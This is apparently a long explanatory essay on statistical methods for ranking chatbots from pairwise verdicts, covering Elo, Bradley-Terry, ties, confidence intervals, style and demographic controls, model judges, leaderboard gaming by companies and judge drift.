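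Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that each Elo update is one gradient-ascent step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using only the latest verdict. Elo therefore uses the same model as Bradley-Terry, but its ratings keep moving instead of settling. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe this as both the drawback and the benefit of updating after every verdict, because ratings that keep moving can follow a chatbot that changes.

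The Bradley-Terry model can't give a finite rating to a chatbot that wins every comparison, because a higher rating always fits its results better. It also can't place two groups of chatbots on one scale if no one has compared a member of one group with a member of the other. Many programs add a small penalty for extreme ratings, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. This gives finite ratings in both cases, but they depend on the penalty, so it is better to collect the missing comparisons.

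### Chatbot Arena's change of method

When Chatbot Arena began using Elo in 2023, its team noticed that the ratings varied considerably. The team looked for a *K* that would keep ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly, and ended up averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the comparisons. This made the ratings stable, but the team also used the spread across shuffles as a confidence interval. Arena later explained that these intervals were too wide because they described Elo ratings from a single order rather than the average.

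The switch to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 barely changed the ranking, and average ratings stayed very similar. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which became wider for new models with few votes. An evaluator who already averages Elo ratings over many shuffles therefore has no reason to expect a different winner from Bradley-Terry, but should expect a better estimate of the result's uncertainty.

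LMArena has since published its software, Arena-Rank, which fits the model and computes 95% intervals in a few lines of code. LMArena reports that it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

### Where zero is

Verdicts determine only the gaps between ratings, so researchers have to choose where to anchor the scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one model's coefficient to 0. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its ratings on 1500, while *PsychePass* (2026), which rates chatbots as therapists, uses a baseline of 100. A rating of 1200 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared directly with a rating of 1200 on another.

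The scale is also a convention. Statistical software usually reports Bradley-Terry coefficients in natural logarithms, and multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the chess scale. If someone multiplies them by 400 instead, a 400-point gap means odds of 2.7 to 1 rather than 10 to 1.

The choice of zero also affects the confidence intervals. In the example where no one compared A with C, fixing B at 1000 gives A a 95% interval of about ±70 points. If we fix C at 1000, A's interval becomes ±98, because it now includes the uncertainty in two gaps. Fixing the average rating gives a narrower interval than either. If the software doesn't fix anything, the interval also includes the uncertainty about where zero is. *CoArena* (2026) gives an example with five systems where this would make the interval thousands of points wide.

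It's better to ask for an interval on the gap between the two chatbots in question, which doesn't depend on the choice of zero.

### How many comparisons are enough

For two chatbots that have faced each other *n* times, with a win rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × (400 / ln 10) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is close to one half, this is about 681/√*n* points.

| Head-to-head comparisons | Margin on the win rate | Margin on the Elo gap |
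|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points | ±68 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±34 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±22 |
| 4,600 | ±1.4 | ±10 |

A chatbot with a true win rate of 55% against another is 35 Elo points better, but 100 comparisons are too few to detect that gap reliably. With about 380 comparisons, the margin of error is as large as the gap, so an evaluation would still miss the difference half of the time. It takes about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

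Choosing pairs more cleverly saves some work, but not much. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that still draws pairs at random, but favors those where another vote would reduce uncertainty more. Estimating the Bradley-Terry coefficients to a given precision took 16,400 votes with this rule and 17,200 with purely random pairing. The rule helped more with estimating the win rate of every individual pair, which took 4,400 votes instead of 6,800.

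The uncertainty in the ratings also makes the ranks uncertain. Arena now reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given the intervals around all the ratings. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. This method is cautious because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap between the models is statistically significant. If two ratings have equal and independent errors, their intervals separate only when the gap is about 40% larger than statistical significance requires.

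### Bootstrap intervals and repeated scenarios

The formula above only covers two chatbots. For three or more, a common method is the bootstrap, which Scale AI's *Methodology* describes step by step. From a set of, say, 5,000 verdicts, the program draws 5,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It fits the ratings to this new set, and repeats the process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each chatbot's ratings form its interval.

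Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives almost identical intervals with much less computation, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). At the same time, it began giving more weight to pairs of models that had been compared less often. This widened the intervals, which led to more ties in the ranking.

The ordinary bootstrap assumes that verdicts are independent, but in most chatbot evaluations they aren't. Suppose an evaluation has 100 scenarios, and ten judges compare A and B on each. If A asked a very good question in a scenario about a job rejection, most of the ten judges will pick A for the same reason. If verdicts on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent ones. The margin of error is then about ±50 points instead of the ±22 that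 the ordinary bootstrap would give.

The solution is to resample whole scenarios, keeping all the verdicts on each one together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared this with resampling single pairs, using proposals for research ideas. Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, which gave six pairs per set and 1,200 comparisons. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, as if there had been only about 740 to 970 independent comparisons. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 repetitions, so the correction didn't affect the conclusion here. It would matter more when chatbots are close or when many judges see the same conversation.

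Verdicts from the same judge can also depend on each other. Someone who likes long replies will repeatedly favour the same chatbots. *CoArena* groups votes by judge because each of its tasks appears only once. *OSCAR* (2026) groups them by prompt. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, resamples individual votes and acknowledges that this doesn't account for people who vote repeatedly.

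If both scenarios and judges repeat, a simple precaution is to compute the intervals once by resampling scenarios and once by resampling judges, then report the wider ones. Two or three model judges are too few to resample, so the result applies only to those judges.

*OSCAR* points out that grouping by prompt won't correct A's rating if position bias has inflated it. Grouping widens the intervals but leaves the bias in place, so the statistical model has to account for it. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one kind of battle favoured the model on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit so that neither would distort the ratings.

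Liu and colleagues also estimate a number for each judge, which multiplies the rating gap in the formula. A judge with a number near zero picks almost at random, and one with a negative number tends to vote against the overall ranking. In simulations with unreliable judges, this cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level with ordinary Elo. I would be careful about using this method for conversations, because the number, which they call "ability", measures agreement with the majority. If most judges want sympathy, someone who sensibly prefers the CV tips will look like a bad judge.

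### What to do with ties

Suppose A beats B in 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40. The usual approach, which Arena adopted in 2023, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, so A scores 60% and leads by 70 Elo points. If we drop the ties, as *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) does in its main fit, A has won 40 of 60 comparisons and leads by 120 points.

A third option is to model the ties. In a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the judge only declares a winner if the difference seems large enough. This adds one unknown number, a threshold *T*, to the formula. A's chance of winning outright is

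1 / (1 + 10^((*T* − *g*)/400)),

where *g* is A's lead, and B's chance is the same with +*g* instead of −*g*. A wins 40% of the time, so *T* − *g* must be about 70. B wins 20% of the time, so *T* + *g* must be about 241. The lead is therefore about 85 points and the threshold about 156.

The three answers measure different things, and none is wrong. The 120 points reflect how often A wins when the judge sees a difference, while the 70 points also account for how often the judge sees none. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know how many ties there were and how the evaluator handled them.

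Counting a tie as half a win pulls the two ratings together, which makes sense if a tie means the chatbots are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tie often means the question was too easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both get it right.

They tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, with about 160,000 battles in total, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws still had to be predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the improvement wasn't just due to using fewer votes.

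GPT-4.1 also scored 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings made hardly any difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the 10% of battles with the largest gaps.

This is good evidence that a draw is a poor measure of whether two models are equal, but weaker evidence for dropping draws altogether. The improvements were small (for Elo on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%), and all four systems updated their ratings one vote at a time, so the result may not hold for a Bradley-Terry fit that uses all the votes at once. People also ask chatbots easy questions, and if two chatbots are equally good on most messages, a company choosing between them should know that.

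Draws pose another problem on Chatbot Arena, where users can choose "tie" or "both are bad". If both choices count as draws, two kind replies to the job applicant are scored the same as two cold ones. I'd record the two choices separately, count ties as half a win in the main ratings, and report the share of ties next to them. Half a win makes even more sense when a model judge's verdict changes after the order of the replies is swapped.

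### Glicko and TrueSkill

An Elo rating doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Glicko, another chess system, adds a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. A new chatbot has a large deviation, so its rating moves quickly at first and more slowly as results accumulate. Glicko also gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. A result against an opponent with a deviation of 350 points counts about two thirds as much as one against an opponent whose rating is known precisely. A later version, Glicko-2, also tracks how erratic each player's results are.

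TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox Live, is similar. It describes each player's skill by an average and a standard deviation, and includes a margin within which it expects a draw. The website LLM Stats uses TrueSkill for its leaderboard and publishes the average minus three standard deviations. For example, a chatbot with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 4 gets a score of 18, while one with an average of 27 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 24. This stops a new chatbot from topping the leaderboard after a few lucky wins. But the first chatbot is probably better despite its lower score, so someone choosing a chatbot should look at both the average and the standard deviation.

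Glicko and TrueSkill still process results in sequence, so the order can affect the ratings. They are most useful when ratings have to be updated live or when the chatbots change. A changing judge is a different problem, because none of these systems can separate a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. When the chatbots are fixed and the record of verdicts is complete, a Bradley-Terry fit with confidence intervals also shows which ratings are uncertain.

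### A comparison of four methods

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between chatbots, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen match, and a chatbot ranks higher the more often walkers visit it.

The tests used two datasets. The Chatbot Arena dataset has 244,978 comparisons between 57 models, spread very unevenly, from 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM dataset has 2,858 comparisons between 11 models, with a little over 500 for each. The first test took sets of three models where the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. The second test fitted the ratings to 75% of the comparisons and used them to predict how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win,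 with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. They advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on *K*, although it made the best predictions on the Arena data. They also dispute Boubdir's remedy of averaging over shuffles, since Elo could still produce different rankings after 10,000 of them. But an average over that many shuffles should be accurate to within about a point, so any models that swapped places must have been practically tied.

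Bradley-Terry's poor predictions on the Arena data are strange. Daynauth and colleagues attribute them to it overestimating models that win most of their comparisons, such as GPT-4 Turbo. But a standard Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's total number of wins, so it shouldn't overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's wins in a similar set of comparisons. The treatment of ties might be responsible. Tang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Elo's accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points below that of the other three systems they tested, which were nearly equal. I therefore wouldn't use these prediction scores as a reason to choose Elo or Glicko over Bradley-Terry.

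In the SLAM results, when every model had about the same number of comparisons, all four methods predicted almost equally well, and their rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with a ranking by plain win rate. An evaluator who can decide which chatbots to compare can therefore make the choice of method matter much less by giving each one a similar number of comparisons against the same opponents.

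## Checking what the ratings measure

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which verdicts an evaluator collected, but not for the possibility that the judges favored longer responses or have different tastes from the people who will use the chatbot.

### Results that don't fit on one scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a single number, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose, as before, that A beats B and B beats C in 60 of 100 comparisons each, but A and C split theirs 50–50. The best-fitting ratings then put A about 23 points above B and B about 23 points above C, which predicts the wrong win rate for every pair.

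| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |
| A against C | 50% | 57% |

The sign of trouble is a set of misses too large for chance. Each win rate here has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a single miss of 7 points would be unremarkable. To assess the misses together, divide each one by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If the model is right, the total should on average equal the number of pairs minus the number of chatbots plus one, which is 1 here. The actual total is 5.4, and chance would produce one that high only about 2% of the time. (Several verdicts on the same scenario also inflate the total, so the test works best with one verdict per scenario.)

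The model can fit badly even when every judge is consistent, because judges can disagree with each other. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank the chatbots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each user is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model would rate all three chatbots equal, although no user does. Separate ratings for each group would help, but training the judges wouldn't.

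Model judges can also contradict themselves on individual answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for two kinds of contradiction in verdicts on answers to 580 open-ended questions. In a cycle, the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but doesn't prefer X to Z. In a tie contradiction, X ties with Y and Y with Z, but X and Z don't tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, 24% of groups of five answers contained at least one contradiction. The figure was 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and 55% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

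Most of the contradictions involved ties. Wang and colleagues had run each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, which throws away how strongly the judge leaned each time. Their remedy is to add up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and take the largest total. For example:

| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
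| B first | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Total | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

This counts as a tie under the usual rule, but as a win for A under the new one. The new rule reduced the share of groups with a contradiction to 6% for GPT-4o, 4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 18% for Llama-3.2-3B.

That's a large drop, but some of the contradictions were harmless. If X is slightly better than Y, and Y slightly better than Z, a sensible judge might miss both small differences and still notice the larger one between X and Z.

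A consistent judge can still be wrong, so agreement with human-checked verdicts is the more important result. That agreement rose only from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the gain may come from the new rule producing fewer ties rather than from better judgments, because a tie counted as an error whenever the reference verdict was a win for one side.

When computing ratings, it seems better to count a weak preference as a partial win than as a full one. In the example, A's average probability of winning is 0.525 and the average probability of a tie is 0.10, so A could get 0.575 of a win if a tie counts as half. This requires the evaluator to have access to the judge's probabilities.

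### Length, formatting and speed

Human graders and model judges both tend to favour longer replies when they see two side by side. One way to measure the effect on ratings is to add style to the Bradley-Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that does this. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally get two replies to a message, one from the model they are using and one from another model, and choose between them without knowing which model wrote which.

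In the natural-logarithm form of the model, the chance that A beats B becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + *g*₃*x*₃)).

Here *a* and *b* are the ratings. The *x* values are the differences between the two replies in length, Markdown formatting (such as headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. The fit estimates the ratings together with the *g* values, which measure how much each difference matters. It can separate the effect of length from the ratings because each chatbot's replies vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's reply is unusually long, the fit attributes those extra wins to length.

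If the fitted model adds 10 Elo points for every 100 extra tokens, and A's replies are usually 200 tokens longer than B's, then length accounts for about 20 points of a 35-point lead in the model. A's lead after correcting for length is about 15 points.

In the Showdown data, the reply on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the two sides are otherwise alike, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer reply's advantage is roughly 180 Elo points. But 2,000 tokens is a large difference, about 1,500 words, and the models that write more may also be better. The changes in rank after the correction are more informative than these raw win rates, which don't isolate the effect of length.

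| Model | No controls | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A large change like Gemini 2.5 Flash's is a sign that the rating depends on style. The corrected rank may not be better, though, for example when the correction controls for loading time. Users preferred slower replies, and Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But a thinking model is slow because it works through the problem before answering. If that improves the answer, controlling for loading time removes credit the model earned. Scale AI acknowledges that factors it didn't measure could explain these preferences.

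The same objection applies to length. A reply to the upset job applicant that acknowledges the fourth rejection and asks about the interview will be longer than one that says "Sorry to hear that." The regression can't separate users' preference for longer replies from their preference for what the extra words said.

A more basic objection is that style is part of what makes a conversation good. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report that communication style was one of four main drivers of preference in a pilot for HUMAINE, a large study of people's preferences between chatbots. For a support line, controlling for tone would remove much of what the evaluation is meant to measure. Controlling for length and Markdown is easier to justify, because a chatbot can often change them without changing its advice.

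An evaluator should therefore report ratings with and without the controls. The uncorrected ratings better predict which chatbot people will pick in a similar comparison. If the two sets of ratings differ, the evaluator can test whether length is the reason by instructing A to keep to B's usual length and running the comparison again. If A's lead disappears, length probably explains it, though the shorter replies may also have left out something useful.

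### Who gave the verdicts

About 58% of Showdown's users were under 35, and 7% were 55 or older. Nearly 90% had at least some college education. This mix of users matters mainly if people differ in which chatbots they like, and HUMAINE was designed to test whether they do.

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. The study covered 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity (how smoothly the model adapts), and trust and safety.

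The statistical model gives each chatbot a general rating, plus adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. It pulls these adjustments towards zero unless the data support them. The final ratings weight each group by its share of the census population. An evaluator with a different audience could use other weights, for instance giving most of the weight to people over 55 for a pensions chatbot.

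Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

These shifts can look bigger than they are, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal ratings, so a tiny change could move them several places. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why age matters more than ethnicity or politics, since the groups had roughly similar numbers of comparisons. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both overall and among older people in both countries. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes an earlier release with 27 models, concluded that the group differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Prolific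 sells access to study participants, so it has an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

The answers to the separate questions were more informative than the overall verdict. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity, a difference that a single rating would hide. The share of ties ranged from 10% for the overall winner to 65% for trust and safety. Most people had asked about things like sport, cooking or their health, and many of those conversations probably gave the models no opportunity to behave unsafely, so the ties don't show that the models were equally safe.

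Frequent ties are a sign that the conversations don't test the quality being rated. To compare chatbots on safety, or on how they respond to distress, an evaluator needs scenarios where those qualities matter.

### Whether model judges share people's taste

The obvious check on a model judge is to compare its ranking with one from people. On *RP-Bench*, a leaderboard for role-play, visitors compared single replies from different models. The resulting community ratings didn't correlate positively with any of the site's model-judge methods, with rank correlations ranging from −0.31 to just below zero.

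This is weak evidence that the judges and the community have opposite tastes. Only 11 models had community ratings, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant. Those ratings ran from 1472 to 1534, while their 95% intervals were about 260 points wide. If the community's ranking is mostly noise, even a judge with exactly the same taste would correlate with it weakly.

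The two sides also judged different material, with the model judge scoring sessions of several turns and the community seeing one reply at a time. When *RP-Bench* had people compare whole 12-turn dialogues, their ranking of 20 models correlated moderately (0.495) with the judge's average Likert scores, based on only 434 votes. The same two Claude models took the top two places in both rankings, so their lead in the judge's scores doesn't necessarily show favouritism, although the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.

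In AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues tested the harder task of telling what one particular person wants. Eleven participants had 200 conversations with chatbots. After each conversation, they ranked three possible replies for each turn: the chatbot's original, a revision that took their preferences into account, and one they had written themselves. Lubrano and colleagues then asked 11 models to predict each participant's order of preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 64.6% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the models produced rankings closer to the reverse of the participant's order than to the order itself.

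One possible reason is that those models preferred polished machine writing to the participant's own draft. If so, they might do better at comparing two chatbots' replies, since both are machine-written. With only 11 participants, the study may also reflect a few people's tastes. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a capable model will know what an upset user wants to hear.

An evaluator can check what the ratings measure by having people judge a few hundred of the pairs that the model judged. These people should resemble the chatbot's users and see as much of each conversation as the model did. A low correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking is hard to interpret when the chatbots are closely matched, so it's better to compare how often the model's verdict on a pair matches a person's with how often two people's verdicts match.

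### Picking the best of many versions

On a public leaderboard, companies have a strong incentive to raise their models' ratings, and they can test several versions before choosing which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for allowing this and counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

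The statistical problem arises even if the versions are identical. Each rating is partly luck, so picking the highest one also selects for good luck. With 3,000 votes per version, each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical versions will be rated about 14 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena without disclosing they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

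Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company would exploit that noise by testing many versions and keeping the best score. Arena's better argument is that the gain is small. It estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough calculation above. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in. If the released version gets as many new votes as it had before, the error from picking the luckiest score falls by half.

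The two sides disagreed most about a simulation in which private testing produced a much larger gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives this gain as around 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. The simulation assumed that the versions differed in true quality, and Arena objected that the researchers had simply chosen how much the versions differed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on this objection, describes a simulation with identical versions, where the effect was negligible.

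Real versions presumably differ, since a company would have little reason to build 27 identical ones. Some of the gain from choosing among them therefore reflects what Arena's voters actually prefer, and new votes won't remove it. Arena considers this a benefit because the leaderboard helps companies find their best models. That's fair if Arena's voters want what other users want, but if they are unusually fond of long, cheerful replies, private testing will favor versions that write them.

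Singh and colleagues also argued that only a few companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena disputed this, saying that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test privately if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Arena published only the score of the version a company released, which he argued encourages companies to game the system.

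The same problem can affect a private evaluation. A team that tries 20 prompts for its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest rating should test the winner again on new conversations. A large drop on the second test is a sign that the first rating was partly luck.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick on April 5. In a post that Willison quotes, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised it with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The downloadable model was a different version.

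Three days later, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the experimental model was optimised for chat.

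The first of two separate problems was that the advertised rating belonged to a model people couldn't get. Arena now requires companies to confirm in writing that the version it tests is identical to the one they will release, and removes a model if it differs. Anyone running an evaluation can take a similar precaution by recording the exact version and settings of each chatbot.

The second problem is harder to fix with a rule. In the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Voters did choose those replies. This could mean that Meta had made its model more pleasant to talk to, or that it had found features that win quick comparisons but become tiresome after a week. We can't tell which from the battles, because voters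 didn't have to keep using the winning model. Asking the same users again some weeks later would be a better test.

### Rankings where there is a right answer

Despite these problems, comparisons work well where researchers can check them. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers, including school maths and graduate-level science, and removed the multiple-choice options so that models had to write out their answers. A judge model then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its verdicts into a ranking of 10 to 27 models.

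On four of the benchmarks, the ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On the fifth, a test of obscure facts called SimpleQA, 20% were in the wrong order. The judge for that test, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly. When it marked each answer separately as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, 38% of the model pairs were in the wrong order. A judge that doesn't know the answer can apparently still tell which of two answers looks more trustworthy. Controlling for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings.

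In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. The judge's choices in these cases still gave some indication of which model was more accurate, partly because weaker models more often kept going after their final answer and repeated themselves. When Remeli and Hardt added this kind of repetition to an answer, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. But when exactly one answer was correct, adding repetition had no clear effect.

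Because of that last result, the study doesn't settle the question for conversations. The judge was asked which answer it was more confident was correct, and a difference in correctness outweighed a superficial one. When two kind replies to an upset user are compared, neither is the correct one, so every comparison is like those in the study where both answers are right. The judge has to rely on other cues, and we can't assume that those cues go with quality in a conversation. Remeli and Hardt say that open-ended tasks remain an open question, and they didn't test models tuned to win comparisons, as the experimental Maverick was. They also removed models with nearly equal accuracy from the main rankings, but people comparing chatbots often have to choose between close rivals.

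An evaluator can test the ratings on chatbots whose correct ranking is known in advance. For example, the evaluator can make three versions of one chatbot that remember only the last ten, four and two messages, respectively. In long conversations where the user refers back to earlier details, the ratings should fall clearly with each cut in memory. If they don't, the judges are missing a fault that real users would notice. A correct ranking suggests that the judges can detect memory failures, but they could still be wrong about empathy.

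## How judges drift when they give absolute scores

Suppose a company uses a model judge to score its chatbot's conversations from 1 to 5, and in March the average is 4.1. By June the judge has become 0.3 points harsher. The company tests a successor that is 0.2 points better. The March judge would have given it 4.3, but the June judge gives it 4.0, so the better chatbot looks worse and the company may drop it.

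Scoring more conversations would only make this mistake more convincing. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, a fall of 0.1 in the average score could easily be due to chance with 100 conversations per chatbot, but is nearly three standard errors from zero with 1,000.

### Human graders

Educational testers call this problem "rater drift" or "differential rater functioning over time", according to *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* distinguishes drift, where a grader's understanding of a concept shifts and the marks become more lenient or severe, from fatigue, where a grader loses focus and makes mistakes. Fatigue adds only noise if the mistakes raise marks about as much as they lower them. But a tired grader may stop noticing faults, which raises the marks, or lose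 patience, which lowers them.

Some of the best measurements of drift come from clinical exams, where examiners mark medical students as they perform tasks. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of this research, describes a study where the marks of the first and last students of the day differed by 3.27%. The study's researchers predicted that two students who failed would have passed in the morning. They attributed the difference to examiner fatigue, but the review also cites evidence that tired examiners miss errors and give higher marks. The students could also explain the difference, because those examined last are different people from those examined first and may be tired themselves.

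*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* avoids that problem by comparing examiners' marks for the same videos. Examiners who saw a video late in their sequence gave it 1.3 points (6.2%) less than those who saw it early. The same percentage drop would lower a score of 4.1 by a quarter of a point, more than the new chatbot's real improvement. However, the marks for all the performances showed no significant linear trend, so this only partly supports drift.

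Drift doesn't show up everywhere either. *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations* covers five years of exams at one UK medical school. Students who took the paediatrics exam on the second day scored 1.8 points higher on average, against a standard deviation of 8.2, but two other exams showed no difference between days. The paediatrics average was also about 10 points lower in 2011 than in 2009. As with the chatbot, we can't tell from the marks alone whether the students, the exam or the examiners had changed.

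The previous item can influence a grader in two opposite ways. Thurstone described contrast, where a very good item makes its neighbour look worse, though the clinical video study found no such effect. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports assimilation, where the marks for earlier essays pull the next mark towards them. Graders differed in how strongly this affected them, and their experience, severity and agreement with other graders explained about half of that variation. Showing the chatbots in random order stops either effect from consistently favouring one of them. Random order doesn't prevent bias in a comparison between March and June, because a June session full of strong chatbots could raise or lower every mark in it.

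The average can also drift without any individual grader changing their standards. If five of ten graders are replaced by people who are 0.6 points harsher, the average drops by 0.3 points. Turnover like this may be why Smith and colleagues found that crowdworkers' scores depended on the day. Training should reduce the problem. In four sets of English school essays used as a benchmark in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), two trained graders' average marks differed by at most 1% of the score range.

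These rates come from exams, and people who grade chatbots may drift by different amounts. They have an extra reason to become harsher, because chatbots keep improving and a reply that impressed a grader two years ago may now seem ordinary. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* presents a model that allows each grader's severity to change gradually over time.

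### Why a model judge's scores move

A language model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, and if it scores each conversation in a separate call, earlier conversations can't affect its scores. With the same prompt, it should score the same conversations the same way in March and in June, apart from some randomness. If its average score changes, the provider may have changed the model, someone may have edited the prompt, the conversations may be different, or the change may come from random sampling.

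Providers replace models often. Guo (2026) points out in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. An evaluator can request a specific version only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through a study. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

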